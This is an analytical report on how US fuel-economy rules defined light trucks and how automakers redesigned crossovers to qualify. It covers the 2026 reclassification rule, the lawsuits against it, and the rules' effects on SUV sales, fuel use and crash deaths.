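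Because the third row had to be "standard equipment", a maker that wanted the truck label had to fit the seats whether or not the buyer had asked for them. On Volkswagen's Tiguan, a compact crossover redesigned for the US market in 2018, the third row was standard with front-wheel drive and cost extra with all-wheel drive. A marketing department would more naturally put extra seats in the more expensive version. Volkswagen may have had other reasons, but the pattern makes sense if the front-wheel-drive Tiguan needed the seats to count as a truck and the all-wheel-drive version did not.

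Both routes involve redesigning a vehicle to qualify as a truck, and both add weight. NHTSA recognized in its 2010 and 2012 standards rules that makers might do this, but it left the criteria unchanged, with some reason. Moving vehicles between categories changes what each fleet can achieve, so the agency would have had to redraw both curves, and companies had already planned their models around the existing definition. The same reasons applied at every later rulemaking, and they grew stronger as more crossovers depended on the definition for their truck status.

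### The clearance that makers gave up

To pass the off-highway test, a vehicle had to meet only four of five clearance minimums, so makers could ignore one. In a study of the 2024 fleet, NHTSA reportedly found that 98.9 percent of the off-highway vehicles that met exactly four missed the 28-degree minimum for approach angle, some with angles as low as 14 degrees. In the agency's 2003 notice, the lowest approach angle among SUVs of this kind was about 26 degrees.

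The geometry explains why makers gave up this one. Approach angle depends on how far the front of the body reaches beyond the front wheels and how high its lower edge sits. If *R* is the height of the wheel's centre above the ground, *x* is the distance from that centre forward to the lower edge of the bumper, and θ is the angle required, the edge must sit at a height of at least

*R* − (*R* − *x* sin θ) ÷ cos θ

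On a typical crossover, *R* is roughly 36 cm and *x* perhaps 85 cm.

| Approach angle | Height of the bumper's lower edge |
|---|---|
| 14 degrees | 20 cm |
| 20 degrees | 29 cm |
| 28 degrees | 40 cm |

To reach an approach angle of 28 degrees, the maker has to raise the bottom of the front bumper to 40 cm, about knee height for shorter adults. The departure angle at the rear needs to be only 20 degrees, so a bumper edge at 29 cm is enough with the same overhang. Shortening the nose instead would be difficult because most crossovers have an engine mounted crosswise over or ahead of the front axle. With the bumper edge at 20 cm, the body could extend only 47 cm ahead of the wheel's centre, about 11 cm beyond the tyre.

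The first row of the table also suggests that an approach angle of 14 degrees comes from the minimum running clearance of 20 cm, which applies to the bumper as well as the rest of the underside. A crossover with its bumper at that minimum has an approach angle of about 14 degrees. Engineers have good reasons to put the bumper that low. A low front edge saves fuel by keeping air from rushing under the body, helps the bumper meet the bumpers of ordinary cars in a crash, and makes the crossover look like a car, which many buyers want.

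For the same reasons, the 98.9 percent is weaker evidence of gaming than it looks. The failures were certainly not random, since each of the five minimums would then account for about a fifth of them. But a company that had never heard of the truck definition and just wanted a tall wagon with all-wheel drive would also have missed the approach angle first. A cluster of models just above 20 cm of running clearance would be better evidence, since buyers have no reason to care about that number. Subaru's 2004 decision to raise the Outback past three minimums and leave its approach angle unchanged is also better evidence, because we know what the design was before the change.

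The finding does establish that the test no longer separated off-road vehicles from others. A vehicle whose front end hits the ground on a 15-degree slope is not built for rough terrain, but the rule put it in the same class as the Jeep.

In its 2025 proposal, NHTSA cited the distorted designs as a reason both to change the definition and to lower the standards, writing that the level of the standards "is justified by the extraordinary distortions the existing regulations have caused". The evidence justifies changing the definition, but does not by itself justify lower standards. Makers put crossovers in the truck category because trucks had easier targets than cars, and the agency could have removed that incentive by raising the truck targets, lowering the car targets or moving the border between the two categories. How much fuel the whole fleet should save is a separate question, on which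 NHTSA had other arguments, including that the United States now exports more petroleum than it imports.

### The new tests

NHTSA proposed the new definition in December 2025. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, signed the final rule on 25 September 2026, and the agency published it five days later. *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (NHTSA, 2026) states its aim as removing "regulatory distortions" that led automakers to designs that neither the market nor families wanted. The proposal would have applied the definition from model year 2028, but the final rule gives automakers until 2030 to plan for it.

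The National Law Review sets out four changes to the criteria:

- a third row of seats no longer makes a vehicle a truck;
- a vehicle can qualify instead through a light-duty "work factor", a score for how much work it can do;
- axle clearance drops out of the off-highway test;
- a vehicle must meet all four of the remaining clearances, at their old values.

Dropping the axle clearance minimum barely loosens the test, since crossovers with independent suspension passed that minimum easily. Requiring vehicles to meet all four other minimums affects these crossovers far more. The 2005 Outback, for example, would fail on its approach angle.

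The work factor has a precedent in the rules for heavy pickups and vans, the class above 8,500 pounds. Since 2011 NHTSA and EPA have scored those by

work factor = 0.75 × (payload + 500 pounds if four-wheel drive) + 0.25 × towing capacity

Payload is the weight a vehicle can carry, and towing capacity is the weight it can pull. A light-duty version can combine the two in different proportions, and its cutoff decides which vehicles pass, but the heavy-duty formula gives an idea of how family vehicles rank. A minivan, a Ford Explorer and a Chevrolet Tahoe each carry about 1,600 or 1,700 pounds, but they can tow about 3,500, 5,000 and 8,000 pounds respectively. With two-wheel drive, they score roughly 2,100, 2,450 and 3,300 on the heavy-duty formula. Because their payloads are so close, any formula that makes towing a reasonable share of the score puts them in the same order.

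| | Through model year 2029 | From model year 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Minivan | Truck, because it has three rows that fold flat or come out | Car: it sits too low for the clearance test and has the lowest work score |
| Ford Explorer | Truck, for the same reason, with either kind of drive | Fails the clearance test, so a car unless its work score reaches the cutoff |
| Chevrolet Tahoe | Truck, for the same reason | Best placed of the three on work score; an off-road version may also pass on clearance |

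Ford's Explorer Timberline, a version sold for off-road use, had an approach angle of 23.5 degrees, well above that of most crossovers but still short of 28. Chevrolet gives the Z71 version of the Tahoe a cut-away front bumper that raises its approach angle above 28 degrees. The Tahoe's GVWR is above 6,000 pounds, so it does not need four-wheel drive to qualify by the off-highway route. If the Tahoe's work score fell below the cutoff, the model could again be split between the two fleets, with the Z71 counted as a truck and versions with the standard bumper counted as cars.

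Pickups stay trucks because they have an open bed. Streetsblog USA's *Why US Roads Are Full of SUVs and Trucks, Part I* (2026) overstates the change by reporting that the rule turns every SUV and pickup into a car, but its estimate that cars will go from 30 to 70 percent of vehicles is close to what NHTSA's figures imply. The agency expects the model year 2031 standards to average 40.2 mpg for cars, 26.4 for trucks and 34.9 overall. Since the overall figure is a harmonic mean, about 71 percent of vehicles must be cars. The same calculation on the agency's figures for the old standards gives about 26 percent. So over 40 percent of new vehicles will change category, more than four times the share that did in 2011.

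### Why the truck standard falls by 14.4 percent

The truck standard rises by about half a percent a year until 2029, then drops by 14.4 percent in 2030. The car standard drops by 0.3 percent that year. NHTSA calls 2030 a bridge year and says the cuts reflect the new make-up of the two fleets.

An invented truck fleet shows how this works. It has 35 crossovers that get 32 mpg and 25 pickups and large SUVs that get 24. The average is

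60 ÷ (35/32 + 25/24) = 28.1 mpg

When the crossovers leave the truck fleet, its average falls 14.6 percent to 24 mpg, although no vehicle has changed. The old fleet just met a standard of 28 mpg, but the remaining trucks would fall about 4 mpg short of it. The crossovers' higher mileage had offset the pickups' lower mileage, as the PT Cruiser's once did for Chrysler's heaviest trucks, and the lower standard compensates makers for losing that offset.

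NHTSA chose to lower the truck standard enough to leave pickups roughly unaffected by the reclassification. It could have kept the standard where it was, or lowered it by less, and so required more of pickups. The car standard hardly changes, probably because the footprint curve already gives larger vehicles, such as the reclassified crossovers, lower targets.

Crossovers face a stricter standard as cars than they would as trucks under the same rule, but the rule also lowers the standards for both. The 2024 standards would have required trucks to average 45.4 mpg in model year 2031 and cars 65.8. The new standard for cars is 40.2 mpg, which is lower than the old one for trucks. The comparison is not exact because the fleets differ, but a typical crossover that is reclassified as a car in 2030 will have an easier target than it would have had as a truck under the 2024 standards.

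Overall, the requirement for 2031 falls from 49.3 mpg to 34.9. Some reports give the old figure as 50.4, NHTSA's projection from 2024.

According to AutoSpies' *It's Official* (2026), the Transportation Department estimates that the rule will save $1,289 in compliance costs per vehicle, add more than $1,600 in fuel costs over the vehicle's life, and raise gasoline use through 2050 by 4.6 percent, or 121 billion gallons. These estimates combine the effects of the lower standards and the new definition, so the effect of the definition alone can't be worked out from them.

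### No penalty, and three lawsuits

A manufacturer that misses these standards will owe nothing, because Congress set the penalty at $0 in July 2025 in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The standards remain law, and they still determine whether a company complies and how many credits it earns. They may have some influence on manufacturers even without a fine, as Japan's standards did with a trivial one, but they are now low enough that NHTSA expects manufacturers to meet them with gasoline engines and ordinary hybrids.

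For now, classifying a crossover as a truck is worth almost nothing to its maker, but that may change. *The Trump administration weakens fuel efficiency standards for new cars* (NPR, 2026) notes that a future administration could change the rules again. A design approved today for 2030 could sell until 2036 or later, across at least one change of president. A cautious company might keep a cheap way to requalify its crossovers as trucks in case the penalty returns.

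Opponents began suing within days. California and a coalition of 26 states, counties and cities filed in the First Circuit in Boston on 2 October, and NRDC filed in the Second Circuit in New York, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California leads lawsuit challenging Trump’s rollback of fuel economy rules* (2026). The Center for Biological Diversity, the Sierra Club, Public Citizen and others filed a third suit. The carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, has backed the government in court.

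The main claim is that NHTSA broke its duty to set standards at the "maximum feasible" level. The agency finds that level by modeling the existing fleet and working out what makers could add to it. Earlier rules included electric vehicles already on sale in that starting fleet. The new rule leaves them out because NHTSA now reads the 1975 act as forbidding it to consider them. The states argue that this forces the agency to ignore millions of real vehicles and results in standards below what the US fleet achieved in 2021 (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Files Lawsuit Challenging Trump Administration’s Rollback of Fuel Economy*, 2026). The environmental groups make a similar comparison with the 2024 fleet (Center for Biological Diversity, *Trump Administration Sued Over Fuel Economy Rollback*, 2026).

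Several of these groups complained about the SUV loophole in 2006. Their public objections to the new rule are about how low the standards are, and they barely mention the truck definition. In its proposal, NHTSA asked that the parts of the rule be severable, so that a court could strike one down and leave the rest. If a court threw out the new standards but kept the new definition, the 2024 standards might return with most crossovers counted as cars. Crossover makers would then have to meet a car curve designed for small and electric vehicles, which no administration has proposed for crossovers. NHTSA would more likely rewrite the standards before that happened. Even if it didn't, the companies would face little immediate cost, because the penalty is zero.

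### Designs that the new edges may reward

*Trump administration rolls back fuel economy standards for automakers*, from The Pulse of NH, quotes the Department of Transportation's claim that reclassification "will eliminate the incentive to add equipment and alter designs for classification purposes". This is close to true while the penalty is zero, but the new definition has little to do with it. If a later Congress restored the penalty, the line between cars and trucks would matter a great deal. At the last rate before the cut, $17 per tenth of a mile per gallon, the 13.8 mpg gap between the car and truck standards would be worth about $2,350 a vehicle. It would be worth less for a car and a truck of equal size, since part of the gap exists because the remaining trucks are bigger. Around 2000 the gap was worth $374.

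The new tests are harder to pass by accident. A third row costs a few hundred dollars and fits in a body the maker would build anyway, while a bumper edge at 40 cm changes the car's look and increases its drag. Some companies would probably still make that change for one version of a model, as Chevrolet already does with the Z71. Height-adjustable suspension might also help a car pass, depending on the setting at which an inspector measures it.

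The work factor looks easier to reach because manufacturers supply the numbers. Payload is GVWR minus the weight of the empty vehicle, and the manufacturer assigns the GVWR. Under the heavy-duty formula, raising the GVWR by 500 pounds adds 375 points, and if that takes it past 6,000 pounds, the vehicle no longer needs four-wheel drive to pass the off-highway test. An extra 1,000 pounds of towing capacity adds 250 points and may need only a larger cooler and a stronger hitch. Honest ratings require stronger parts, which add weight, and an owner who tows the advertised load will find out if those parts are missing. But most owners of family SUVs never tow anything near the limit. Like the removable seat in the 1980s, towing capacity could become a real ability that few people use but that decides the vehicle's category.

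An open bed may turn out to be the cheapest way to qualify a vehicle as a truck. The 2026 changes keep that criterion, still without a minimum length, so a vehicle like Subaru's Baja would qualify again. Ford's Maverick and Hyundai's Santa Cruz are current pickups based on crossovers, with beds of about four to four and a half feet. People buy them because they are useful. They are also fairly efficient, and once crossovers leave the truck fleet, a company that sells heavy pickups will have few other efficient trucks to offset them. If the truck standard ever became hard to meet again, the company might find it easier to sell more small pickups at a discount than to make its large ones more efficient.

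Vehicles reclassified as cars face a second threshold. From 2030, the share of a crossover's parts that come from North America will decide whether it joins its maker's domestic or imported car fleet. Only the domestic fleet has a minimum average fuel economy that does not depend on the mix of vehicle sizes, so a company with a low-mileage crossover could have a reason to buy more of its parts outside North America.

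Researchers could check some of this with the method Ito and Sallee used in Japan. The work factor has a single cutoff, so vehicles redesigned to qualify should bunch just above it. The models on sale in 2026, designed before the cutoff existed, provide the comparison. Approach angles are as useful, because so few crossovers are near 28 degrees today. The new boundary will also initially carry no fine. If models bunch at the cutoffs anyway, companies are responding to something other than the penalty, such as a wish to comply or a fear that a future Congress will restore the fine. If they bunch only after a penalty returns, money was probably the main reason.

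## How much of the shift the rules caused, and what it cost

The light-truck share of new vehicles has more than tripled since 1975, and SUVs account for almost all of the increase. The rules probably caused less than half of that increase. They affected which SUVs counted as trucks more than whether Americans bought SUVs, and SUVs also spread in countries that never had the American definition. In its 2025 proposal, NHTSA calls its truck criteria one of several likely causes.

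### From a fifth of new vehicles to two thirds

EPA's annual trends report (2026) has the longest consistent series, covering new light vehicles since model year 1975. The table gives percentages of all new vehicles.

| Model year | All light trucks | Truck SUVs | Pickups | Vans | SUVs that count as cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 19.3 | 1.7 | 13.1 | 4.5 | 0.1 |
| 1980 | 16.5 | 1.6 | 12.7 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
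| 1990 | 29.6 | 5.1 | 14.5 | 10.0 | 0.5 |
| 2000 | 41.2 | 15.2 | 15.8 | 10.2 | 3.7 |
| 2005 | 44.4 | 20.6 | 14.5 | 9.3 | 5.1 |
| 2012 | 35.6 | 20.6 | 10.1 | 4.9 | 9.4 |
| 2018 | 52.0 | 35.0 | 13.9 | 3.1 | 11.3 |
| 2024 | 65.7 | 49.6 | 14.1 | 2.0 | 10.6 |

The truck share fell between 1975 and 1980, rose to 44.4 percent by 2005 and dropped to 35.6 percent in 2012. It then gained 30 percentage points in twelve years, slightly more than it had gained from 1980 to 2005. The fastest growth therefore came after NHTSA narrowed the truck definition in 2011.

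The growth in light trucks came from vehicles that could replace a family car. The pickup share rose by only one percentage point in almost fifty years, even though pickups have always counted as trucks and the import tariff also protected them from foreign competition. Easier treatment therefore did not by itself make a truck more popular.

Other counts differ from this one mainly because EPA applies today's definition to every earlier year. A two-wheel-drive SUV from 2000 was legally a truck when new, but EPA now counts it as a car. Counting those SUVs as trucks gives a truck share of 44.9 percent for 2000, which matches the EIA's figure of nearly 45 percent. The EIA's figure of just under 10 percent for 1979 probably covers only trucks up to 6,000 pounds, since no others had a standard that year. Yacobucci's figure of more than half for 2001 probably includes pickups too heavy to fall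 under the standards.

NHTSA's proposal puts light trucks at 64.7 percent of the market "today", a point below EPA's final count for 2024, but elsewhere states that 68 percent of the fleet meets the truck definition. The second figure is probably higher because NHTSA left electric vehicles out of the fleet it analysed. About 30 percent of car SUVs were battery-electric in 2024, compared with 4 percent of truck SUVs and 2 percent of pickups. Without battery-electric vehicles, EPA's figures also give a truck share of 68 percent.

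### More SUVs, or more SUVs that count as trucks

To measure how much of the shift the rules caused, one would need to know what the US truck share would have been with the same gasoline prices, incomes and tastes but a single standard for all family vehicles. Nobody can observe that share, and it would depend on whether the single standard was as strict as the one for cars or as lenient as the one for trucks, because a strict standard would have made all large vehicles more expensive to sell.

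A sedan buyer added to the truck share only by switching to an SUV that qualified as a truck. The rules affected whether an SUV qualified much more directly than whether buyers chose one, because buyers do not care which legal category their vehicle belongs to.

According to EPA figures, SUVs made up 30 percent of new vehicles in 2012, and 69 percent of those SUVs counted as trucks. By 2024, SUVs made up 60 percent of new vehicles, and 82 percent of them counted as trucks. If that proportion had stayed at 69 percent, the truck share in 2024 would have been about 57 percent. Of the 30 points that trucks gained over those years, roughly 8 came from a higher proportion of SUVs qualifying as trucks, 21 from more people buying SUVs, and 1 from pickups and vans combined.

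The effect of the rules could be smaller or larger than the 8 points. Some buyers wanted all-wheel drive for snow and would have chosen it under any law. But the rules may also have increased the number of SUVs, because a company that could no longer sell a large wagon profitably had reason to promote a crossover instead.

According to EPA, 77 percent of SUVs weighing up to about 3,700 pounds empty met the truck definition in 2024, the highest share since at least 2000. Makers can usually choose whether these lighter SUVs qualify as trucks, while most heavier SUVs exceed 6,000 pounds GVWR and generally count as trucks anyway.

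Mazda's fleet changed quickly after it made all-wheel drive standard on its CX line of SUVs from model year 2022. By 2024, 90 percent of the vehicles it made for the US market were truck SUVs, and none were SUVs that counted as cars. Customers could no longer buy a new Mazda SUV with two-wheel drive. Mazda may have found that few people wanted one, and offering a single drivetrain saves money, but the truck classification gave it another reason.

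### Studies of prices and sales

Two papers from 1997 made the early case that the rules moved buyers into trucks. In *The Regulation of Fuel Economy and the Demand for "Light Trucks"*, Paul Godek argued that the car standard had made large cars harder to get, so buyers who wanted a large vehicle turned to trucks. In *Fuel Economy Standards, New Vehicle Sales, and Average Fuel Efficiency*, Steven Thorpe simulated the market and found that a stricter standard could lower average fuel economy, because some buyers would move to trucks and Asian makers, which easily met the standard, would sell larger and more luxurious cars.

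Both papers study shifts in the sales mix, and both predate the crossover boom. The car standard rose steeply from 1978 to 1985, but gasoline prices soared and then collapsed in the same period, and the minivan arrived near the end of it. Both papers rely on a few years of data from one national market, which makes it hard to separate the effects of these changes.

In *The Effects of the Corporate Average Fuel Efficiency Standards in the US* (1998), Pinelopi Goldberg used a household spending survey from the 1980s to estimate how people chose vehicles and how far they drove them, then added a model of how competing carmakers set prices. In the short run, people hardly changed their driving when fuel costs rose, but they responded to fuel costs and vehicle prices when choosing what to buy. A company could therefore comply by raising the prices of its inefficient models and lowering those of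 its efficient ones. This supports the idea that CAFE could shift the mix of sales. But the method takes the models on offer largely as given, so it could not show whether carmakers designed vehicles to qualify as light trucks, such as by building a van around a flat floor or raising a wagon by an inch.

Mark Jacobsen's *Evaluating US Fuel Economy Standards in a Model with Producer and Household Heterogeneity* (2013) adds that the standards constrained some companies more than others. Some European makers paid penalties, the large American companies only just met the standards, and Honda and Toyota exceeded them comfortably. In his simulations, the American companies bore most of the loss in profit. The rules can therefore have caused a truck boom mainly at companies that the car standard actually constrained.

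Kiso (2017), in *Evaluating New Policy Instruments of the Corporate Average Fuel Economy Standards*, simulated the change from flat to footprint-based targets, using data on 457 vehicle models from model year 2001 and 5,884 households that owned one. He set each version of the rules to produce almost the same average fuel economy, within 0.1 percent, so that harm from a lenient standard would not be blamed on the footprint design. In the simulation, footprint targets made little difference to total gasoline use or buyers' welfare, but they helped companies that sold large vehicles.

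This result doesn't necessarily contradict Whitefoot and Skerlos, whose simulated vehicles grew by 2 to 32 percent. Their model let companies change the size of each vehicle, while Kiso's has them respond by changing the fuel economy of existing models. He therefore tests whether the mix of vehicles sold shifted, and finds that it changed little, but he doesn't test how much companies would redesign their vehicles.

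Kiso also found that letting a company transfer credits between its own car and truck fleets cut gasoline use by 0.1 to 0.3 percent. Companies made their trucks more efficient and their cars less so, which saved fuel because people drive trucks farther than cars. The saving was small, but it came from partly removing the separation between the two fleets, without lowering average fuel economy.

### What truck status was worth in 2022

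None of these studies covers the years when crossovers became dominant. The best evidence for that period is about the size of the incentive. A 2023 article in Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, estimates what a carmaker could gain in compliance credits under the 2022 rules by changing a vehicle, and compares this with what buyers would pay for a similar change.

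| Change | Value of credits | Value to buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Footprint from 45 to 55 square feet | $2,700 | $12,000 |
| Car becomes a light truck | $3,100 | $8,900, for all-wheel drive |

These credits were worth far more than the penalties of earlier years. Under the 2014 targets, truck status saved a company at most $309 on a 45-square-foot vehicle. By 2022 the standards were much stricter, and EPA's greenhouse gas standards, which used the same two categories, added to the value. The figures are for a vehicle whose fuel economy stays the same. All-wheel drive and extra size both increase fuel use, so the true gain was smaller.

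Resources concludes that buyers' preferences provided an incentive three or four times as large as the rules did, but that the rules' incentive of several thousand dollars a vehicle could still be enough to change what companies build. The second point is probably more important, because the average value to buyers is a poor guide to the people whose choices the rules could change.

Suppose all-wheel drive costs $1,500 to fit, an invented but plausible figure. A buyer who values it at $5,000 will get it under any rules. The credit matters only for buyers who value it at less than $1,500, because without the credit the maker would sell them a two-wheel-drive version. With a $3,100 credit, the maker gains by fitting all-wheel drive even if such a buyer pays nothing extra, as long as the loss of fuel economy does not use up too much of the credit. The effect of the rules therefore depends on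 how many buyers value all-wheel drive at less than it costs to fit. Even with an average valuation of $8,900, there could be many such buyers in Florida and very few in Vermont.

The estimate for size raises another doubt. Whitefoot's assumption about production costs implies that ten more square feet would add around $3,700 to the cost of a small car. If typical buyers valued that space at $12,000, companies would have had a strong reason to enlarge their cars even without the rules, and cars should have grown much more than they did. Buyers may value the space less than the estimate implies, or adding it may cost more.

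Actual growth has been modest. EPA finds that the average footprint rose by 5.4 percent from 2008 to 2024, from 48.9 to 51.5 square feet, though it has less confidence in the data from before 2011. Truck SUVs grew by 3.3 percent, sedans and wagons by 3.4, car SUVs by 3.7, pickups by 3.9 and vans by 5.2. Roughly two thirds of the increase therefore came from vehicles growing within their own type, and the rest from buyers switching to larger types.

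The growth is near the bottom of Whitefoot and Skerlos's range, even though the standards became stricter than the ones they modelled, so their highest estimates now look wrong. The lower ones could still be right, but a mild taste for roomier cars would also produce growth of 3 or 4 percent over sixteen years, so it is impossible to tell from the trend whether the footprint slope caused any of it. Causal evidence has to come from Japan, where Ito and Sallee found vehicles bunched just above the weight boundaries.

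### Companies with and without a reason to reclassify

Jacobsen's distinction between constrained and unconstrained companies offers a simple way to check whether the car standard caused the shift. If it did, companies that struggled to meet it should have moved into trucks more than those that met it easily. Kiso lists each large company's fuel economy standards, averages and sales for 2001 and 2014, and EPA gives each company's mix of vehicles for 2024. In the table, "surplus" is how many miles per gallon the company's US-built cars averaged above their standard. The truck shares are percentages of all vehicles the company sold or made for the US market.

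| Company | Car surplus, 2001 | Car surplus, 2014 | Truck share, 2001 | Truck share, 2014 | Truck share, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors | 0.8 | 0.5 | 46 | 43 | 70 |
| Ford | 0.2 | 2.4 | 56 | 46 | 89 |
| Chrysler | 0.4 | −1.6 | 66 | 69 | 96 |
| Nissan | 0.4 | 6.9 | 47 | 29 | 39 |
| Toyota | 6.7 | 2.5 | 33 | 35 | 64 |
| Honda | 5.2 | 4.8 | 25 | 40 | 47 |

(Chrysler's figures include Mercedes cars in 2001, Fiats in 2014 and the other Stellantis brands in 2024.)

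Honda's truck share rose the most from 2001 to 2014, although the company had almost nothing to gain from the truck label. Its cars beat the car standard by about 5 mpg in both years, and its trucks beat their standard too. Its truck sales doubled, from about 282,000 to 578,000, even though NHTSA moved two-wheel-drive crossovers out of the truck category during that period. Demand is the obvious explanation. Truck share fell at Ford and Nissan, which had barely met the car standard in 2001.

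After 2014 the pattern changed. Nissan and Honda, which had the most room to spare under the car standards, increased their truck shares by 10 and 7 percentage points. General Motors, Ford and Chrysler increased theirs by between 27 and 43 points. One would expect this if stricter standards had begun to push constrained companies to sell more trucks.

Toyota does not fit this pattern, however. Its imported cars were almost 8 mpg above their standard in 2014, so its car fleet as a whole was doing well against the rules, yet its truck share still rose by 29 points. Its trucks had missed their own standard that year, though, and putting efficient crossovers in the truck fleet would have helped. The American companies also had other reasons to abandon cars. Ford, which made far more money on pickups and SUVs, announced in 2018 that it would stop selling nearly all its sedans in North America.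 Six companies are too few to separate these explanations, but the comparison makes it hard to argue that the rules drove the shift before 2014, and somewhat easier to argue that they contributed afterwards.

### Gasoline prices, incomes and profits

Gasoline prices explain the turning points better than any change in the rules. Prices were fairly stable through the 1990s, while the truck share climbed. They rose steeply from about 2002 and passed $4 a gallon in 2008, and the truck share dropped between 2005 and 2012. Prices fell sharply in late 2014, and the share resumed its rise.

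The explanation works less well for recent years. Gasoline reached a record of about $5 a gallon in June 2022, yet the truck share stayed close to 63 percent from 2021 to 2023. One reason is that SUVs no longer use as much extra fuel. On EPA's figures, a truck SUV from 2005 burned 208 gallons more than a sedan or wagon over 12,000 miles. By 2024 the difference was 109 gallons. At $3 a gallon, that cuts the SUV's extra fuel cost from about $620 a year to $330.

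Most of this change came from building SUVs like cars, with lighter bodies and smaller engines, and tighter truck standards probably encouraged it. If so, the rules made SUVs more attractive by making them cheaper to drive, an effect separate from any loophole.

Incomes matter too, but they changed too slowly to explain why the truck share nearly doubled in twelve years. In the households Kiso studied, buyers of new SUVs in 2001 earned about $80,000 on average and buyers of new cars about $68,000. SUV households were also slightly larger, and van households larger still. As families grew richer, more of them could pay for space, a higher seat and all-wheel drive. These figures compare different households in a single year, so they can't establish that a particular family would switch to an SUV if its income rose, though such an effect is plausible.

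The importance of profits was clearest in model year 2021, when a shortage of computer chips limited production. Companies put many of the chips they had into their most profitable vehicles, and the truck share rose from 56.1 to 62.9 percent in one year, though the definition of a truck had not changed. But the profits on trucks depend partly on other causes of the shift. Trucks earn more partly because people want them, partly because the tariff limits competition in pickups, and partly because a lenient standard lets companies spend less on fuel-saving technology.

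### SUVs in Europe and China

The strongest evidence that the rules did not cause most of the shift comes from abroad. The International Energy Agency (2019), in *Growing preference for SUVs challenges emissions reductions in passenger car market*, found that SUVs' share of car sales worldwide had risen from less than a fifth to about two fifths in a decade. SUVs made up nearly half of sales in the United States and about a third in Europe. Their share has since passed half in Europe, where gasoline costs roughly twice as much as in the United States, and reached about half in China. Neither Europe nor China has a separate, easier fuel economy standard for family vehicles with rear seats that fold flat or enough clearance for a 20-centimetre obstacle.

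Some crossovers also went on sale abroad before they reached the United States, so the rest of the world was not simply receiving vehicles designed for American law. Toyota launched the RAV4, one of the first crossovers, in Japan and Europe in 1994, about two years before it reached the United States. Nissan's Qashqai, which did much to make crossovers popular in Europe, went on sale there in 2007 and in the United States a decade later, as the Rogue Sport.

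Europe and China are imperfect comparisons because their rules could also favor SUVs. Europe's weight-based targets are easier on heavier cars. China's first fuel limits, from 2005, rose in steps with weight and allowed more fuel for off-road vehicles and those with three rows of seats. But the benefits to SUVs differed greatly in size and form across the three markets, while the outcome was similar, which suggests that buyers' tastes and carmakers' profits caused most of the shift.

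The rules could still have added to a worldwide trend. If taste alone would have taken SUVs to 50 percent of the American market and the rules added 10 points, the United States would look much as it does now, with somewhat more SUVs than other countries. But it would look the same if the rules had added nothing and the extra 10 points came from cheap gasoline and wide roads.

A better comparison is of features that the American rules reward and that are optional for buyers elsewhere. Most crossovers in Europe have front-wheel drive. In the United States, excluding battery-electric vehicles, about 87 percent of SUVs meet the truck definition, and most of the lighter ones need all-wheel drive to do so. Snow does not explain the whole difference, since Norway and Austria also have plenty. American buyers may care more about towing, resale value or having the better-equipped version. Still,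 the effect of the rules should appear in all-wheel drive, the feature in which American crossovers differ most from European ones.

The rules therefore probably caused a good part of the increase in the proportion of SUVs that count as trucks, and a smaller part of the much larger increase in SUVs. The evidence is consistent with the rules having caused between a tenth and a third of the growth since 2012, but that range is a judgement, and no study has estimated it. The share before 2005 is even harder to judge, because the minivan counted as a truck only under a favourable reading of the law, while the Explorer would have been a truck under almost any definition.

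### Fuel and emissions

The change in the mix of vehicles explains essentially all of the decline in average fuel economy that ACEEE (2016) found between 1990 and 2004. If the vehicles of 2005 had sold in the proportions of 1990, EPA's figures give an average of 21.1 mpg, almost exactly the 21.2 of 1990. The actual average was 19.9. (These are EPA's estimates for real driving, not CAFE test results.)

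After 2004, technology improved fast enough to outweigh the shift. The average reached a record 27.2 mpg in 2024, 41 percent higher than in 2004, but it would have risen more if people had kept buying the same types of vehicle. The following figures use each type's 2024 fuel economy and change only the proportions.

| Proportions of vehicle types | Average (mpg) | Gallons per 12,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
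| As in 2024 | 27.2 | 441 |
| As in 2012 | 29.7 | 404 |
| As in 1975 | 30.4 | 394 |

The shift since 2012 thus raised fuel use by about 9 percent, or 37 gallons a year for the average new vehicle. This figure counts electric vehicles at their gasoline equivalent, but leaving out battery-electric and plug-in models hardly changes the percentage. Across the 14.8 million vehicles of model year 2024, the increase is almost 550 million gallons a year, about a day and a half of the country's gasoline use. Each new model year adds a similar amount to annual fuel use until the older vehicles are scrapped.

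Resources cites a similar figure from EPA's 2023 proposal for new emission standards, which estimated that larger vehicles and the shift from cars to trucks had raised average emission rates by about 10 percent. This figure measures the effect of the whole shift, including SUVs that buyers would have chosen anyway, although people sometimes quote it as the effect of the loophole.

The part due to the rules is much smaller and can be estimated roughly in two ways. One is to assume the rules caused some share of the total. If they caused a quarter of the change in vehicle mix since 2012, they added about 9 gallons of fuel a year per new vehicle, or 2 percent.

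The other estimate starts from the eight in every hundred new vehicles that count as trucks but would have counted as cars at the 2012 rate. Under the 2014 targets, a truck with a footprint of 45 square feet could burn about 65 gallons a year more than a car of the same size. If companies used all of that allowance, the extra fuel would average 5 gallons a year across all new vehicles, an increase of a little over 1 percent. The true figure could be higher or lower, because the car and truck targets were further apart in some later years and some of these SUVs would have qualified as trucks without any incentive.

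The second estimate concerns how much fuel use the light-truck label permits, which can differ from how much fuel the vehicle burns. Subaru's truck SUVs averaged 28.7 mpg in 2024, the same as its sedans and wagons. As with the PT Cruiser, any harm would come from the less efficient vehicles that their surplus credits allow Subaru, or a company that buys the credits, to sell.

Both incentives are now gone. Congress cut the CAFE penalty to zero, and EPA abolished its greenhouse gas standards in February 2026. But vehicles stay on the road for fifteen years or more, so the mix that companies produced up to 2025 will affect gasoline use into the 2040s.

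### Crash deaths

In 1975 the average sedan or wagon was 46 pounds heavier than the average pickup, EPA reports, and the lightest and heaviest vehicle types differed by only about 215 pounds. By 2024 the average pickup outweighed the average sedan or wagon by about 1,700 pounds. The dissenters on the Academy's committee had worried about this kind of spread in 2002.

*Pounds That Kill* (2014), by Michael Anderson and Maximilian Auffhammer, used police records of collisions to measure how a vehicle's weight affects the risk of death for people in the vehicle it hits. Among people in vehicles of the same weight, being hit by a vehicle that was 1,000 pounds heavier raised the risk by 40 to 50 percent. Buyers of heavy vehicles do not pay for this danger to others. The paper estimated its total cost as equivalent to a gasoline tax of $0.97 to $2.17 a gallon.

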